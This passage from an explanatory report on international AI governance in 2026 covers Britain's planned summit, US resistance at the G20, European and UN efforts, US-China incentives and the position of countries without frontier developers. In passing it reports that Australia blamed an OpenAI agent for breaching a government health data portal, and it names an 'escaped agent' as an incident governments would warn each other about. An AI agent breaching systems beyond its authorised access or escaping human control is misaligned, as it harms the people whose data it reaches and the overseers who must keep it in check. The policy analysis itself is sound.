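Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If developers keep up the pace of the past year, they could release several more generations of models before the summit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting the compact ahead of a dedicated British AI law, so a failed negotiation could leave Britain with neither.

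The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition is the immediate obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official who said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20 agreed on principles for emerging technologies in September, but IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) says they aimed to speed up innovation and investment. Trump told the UN that month that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", quoted in LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

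Britain has few ways to change his mind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It does have its testing institute, which Burnham is offering to other countries, and it has brought the United States and China into talks before. Both signed the statement on AI risks at the 2023 British summit, though the statement didn't require either of them to restrict a developer.

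Norway and Finland are leading a separate effort, backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that the effort's mostly European backers want binding safety measures, and that neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Britain has not joined either. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, criticised that decision but thought Britain wanted to stay close to Washington partly to keep its special access to American models.

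The European Commission has invited the main developers to talks. It has more leverage over them than Britain does, because it can fine them under the AI Act.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel summarises evidence in a yearly report but can't prescribe policy, and military AI is outside its remit. It could give rival governments a common set of facts, though American opposition makes that harder.

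### Can China and the United States agree on limits?

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. Each regards AI as a strategic advantage, and a limit on the pace of development would require each to give up some of it without being sure the other had done the same. Trump's opposition to global rules adds a political obstacle, at least until January 2029.

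Others think the United States and China share enough interests to begin cooperating. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi also has an interest in slowing the United States, which is ahead, so his appeal is weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself.

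The disagreement is partly about the two governments' incentives. If both mainly fear losing control of AI, their situation is close to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. Reliable information about each other could then be enough to sustain restraint. If either government expects a small lead to bring lasting power, it will want to go faster whatever the other does. Cooperation on incidents makes sense in both cases, because a government loses little by warning the other about an escaped agent. A joint slowdown would be much harder, and there is no sign so far that the two governments are negotiating one.

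### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate, but their citizens face the risks too. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. These countries also depend on foreign companies for access to frontier AI. In an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral asks what would happen to a country that America cut off: "Are your factories going to still run?" The American export controls of June 2026 showed that a country could lose access with almost no warning.

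The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up would be hopeless, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It recommends building data centres instead, where a country could run open-weight models if it lost access to better ones. A country that plans on this fallback has a reason to oppose strict limits on open models, even if it wants strict rules for OpenAI and Anthropic.

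Demis Hassabis expects other countries to sign up to an American system if the United States moves first. They might, but they would have had little say in rules that also determine which models their hospitals and factories can use. A few could bargain for a larger role. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Others have more to gain from acting together. Britain said in April that it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If those countries required the same tests before a model went on sale, a developer would have to pass them or give up several large markets.
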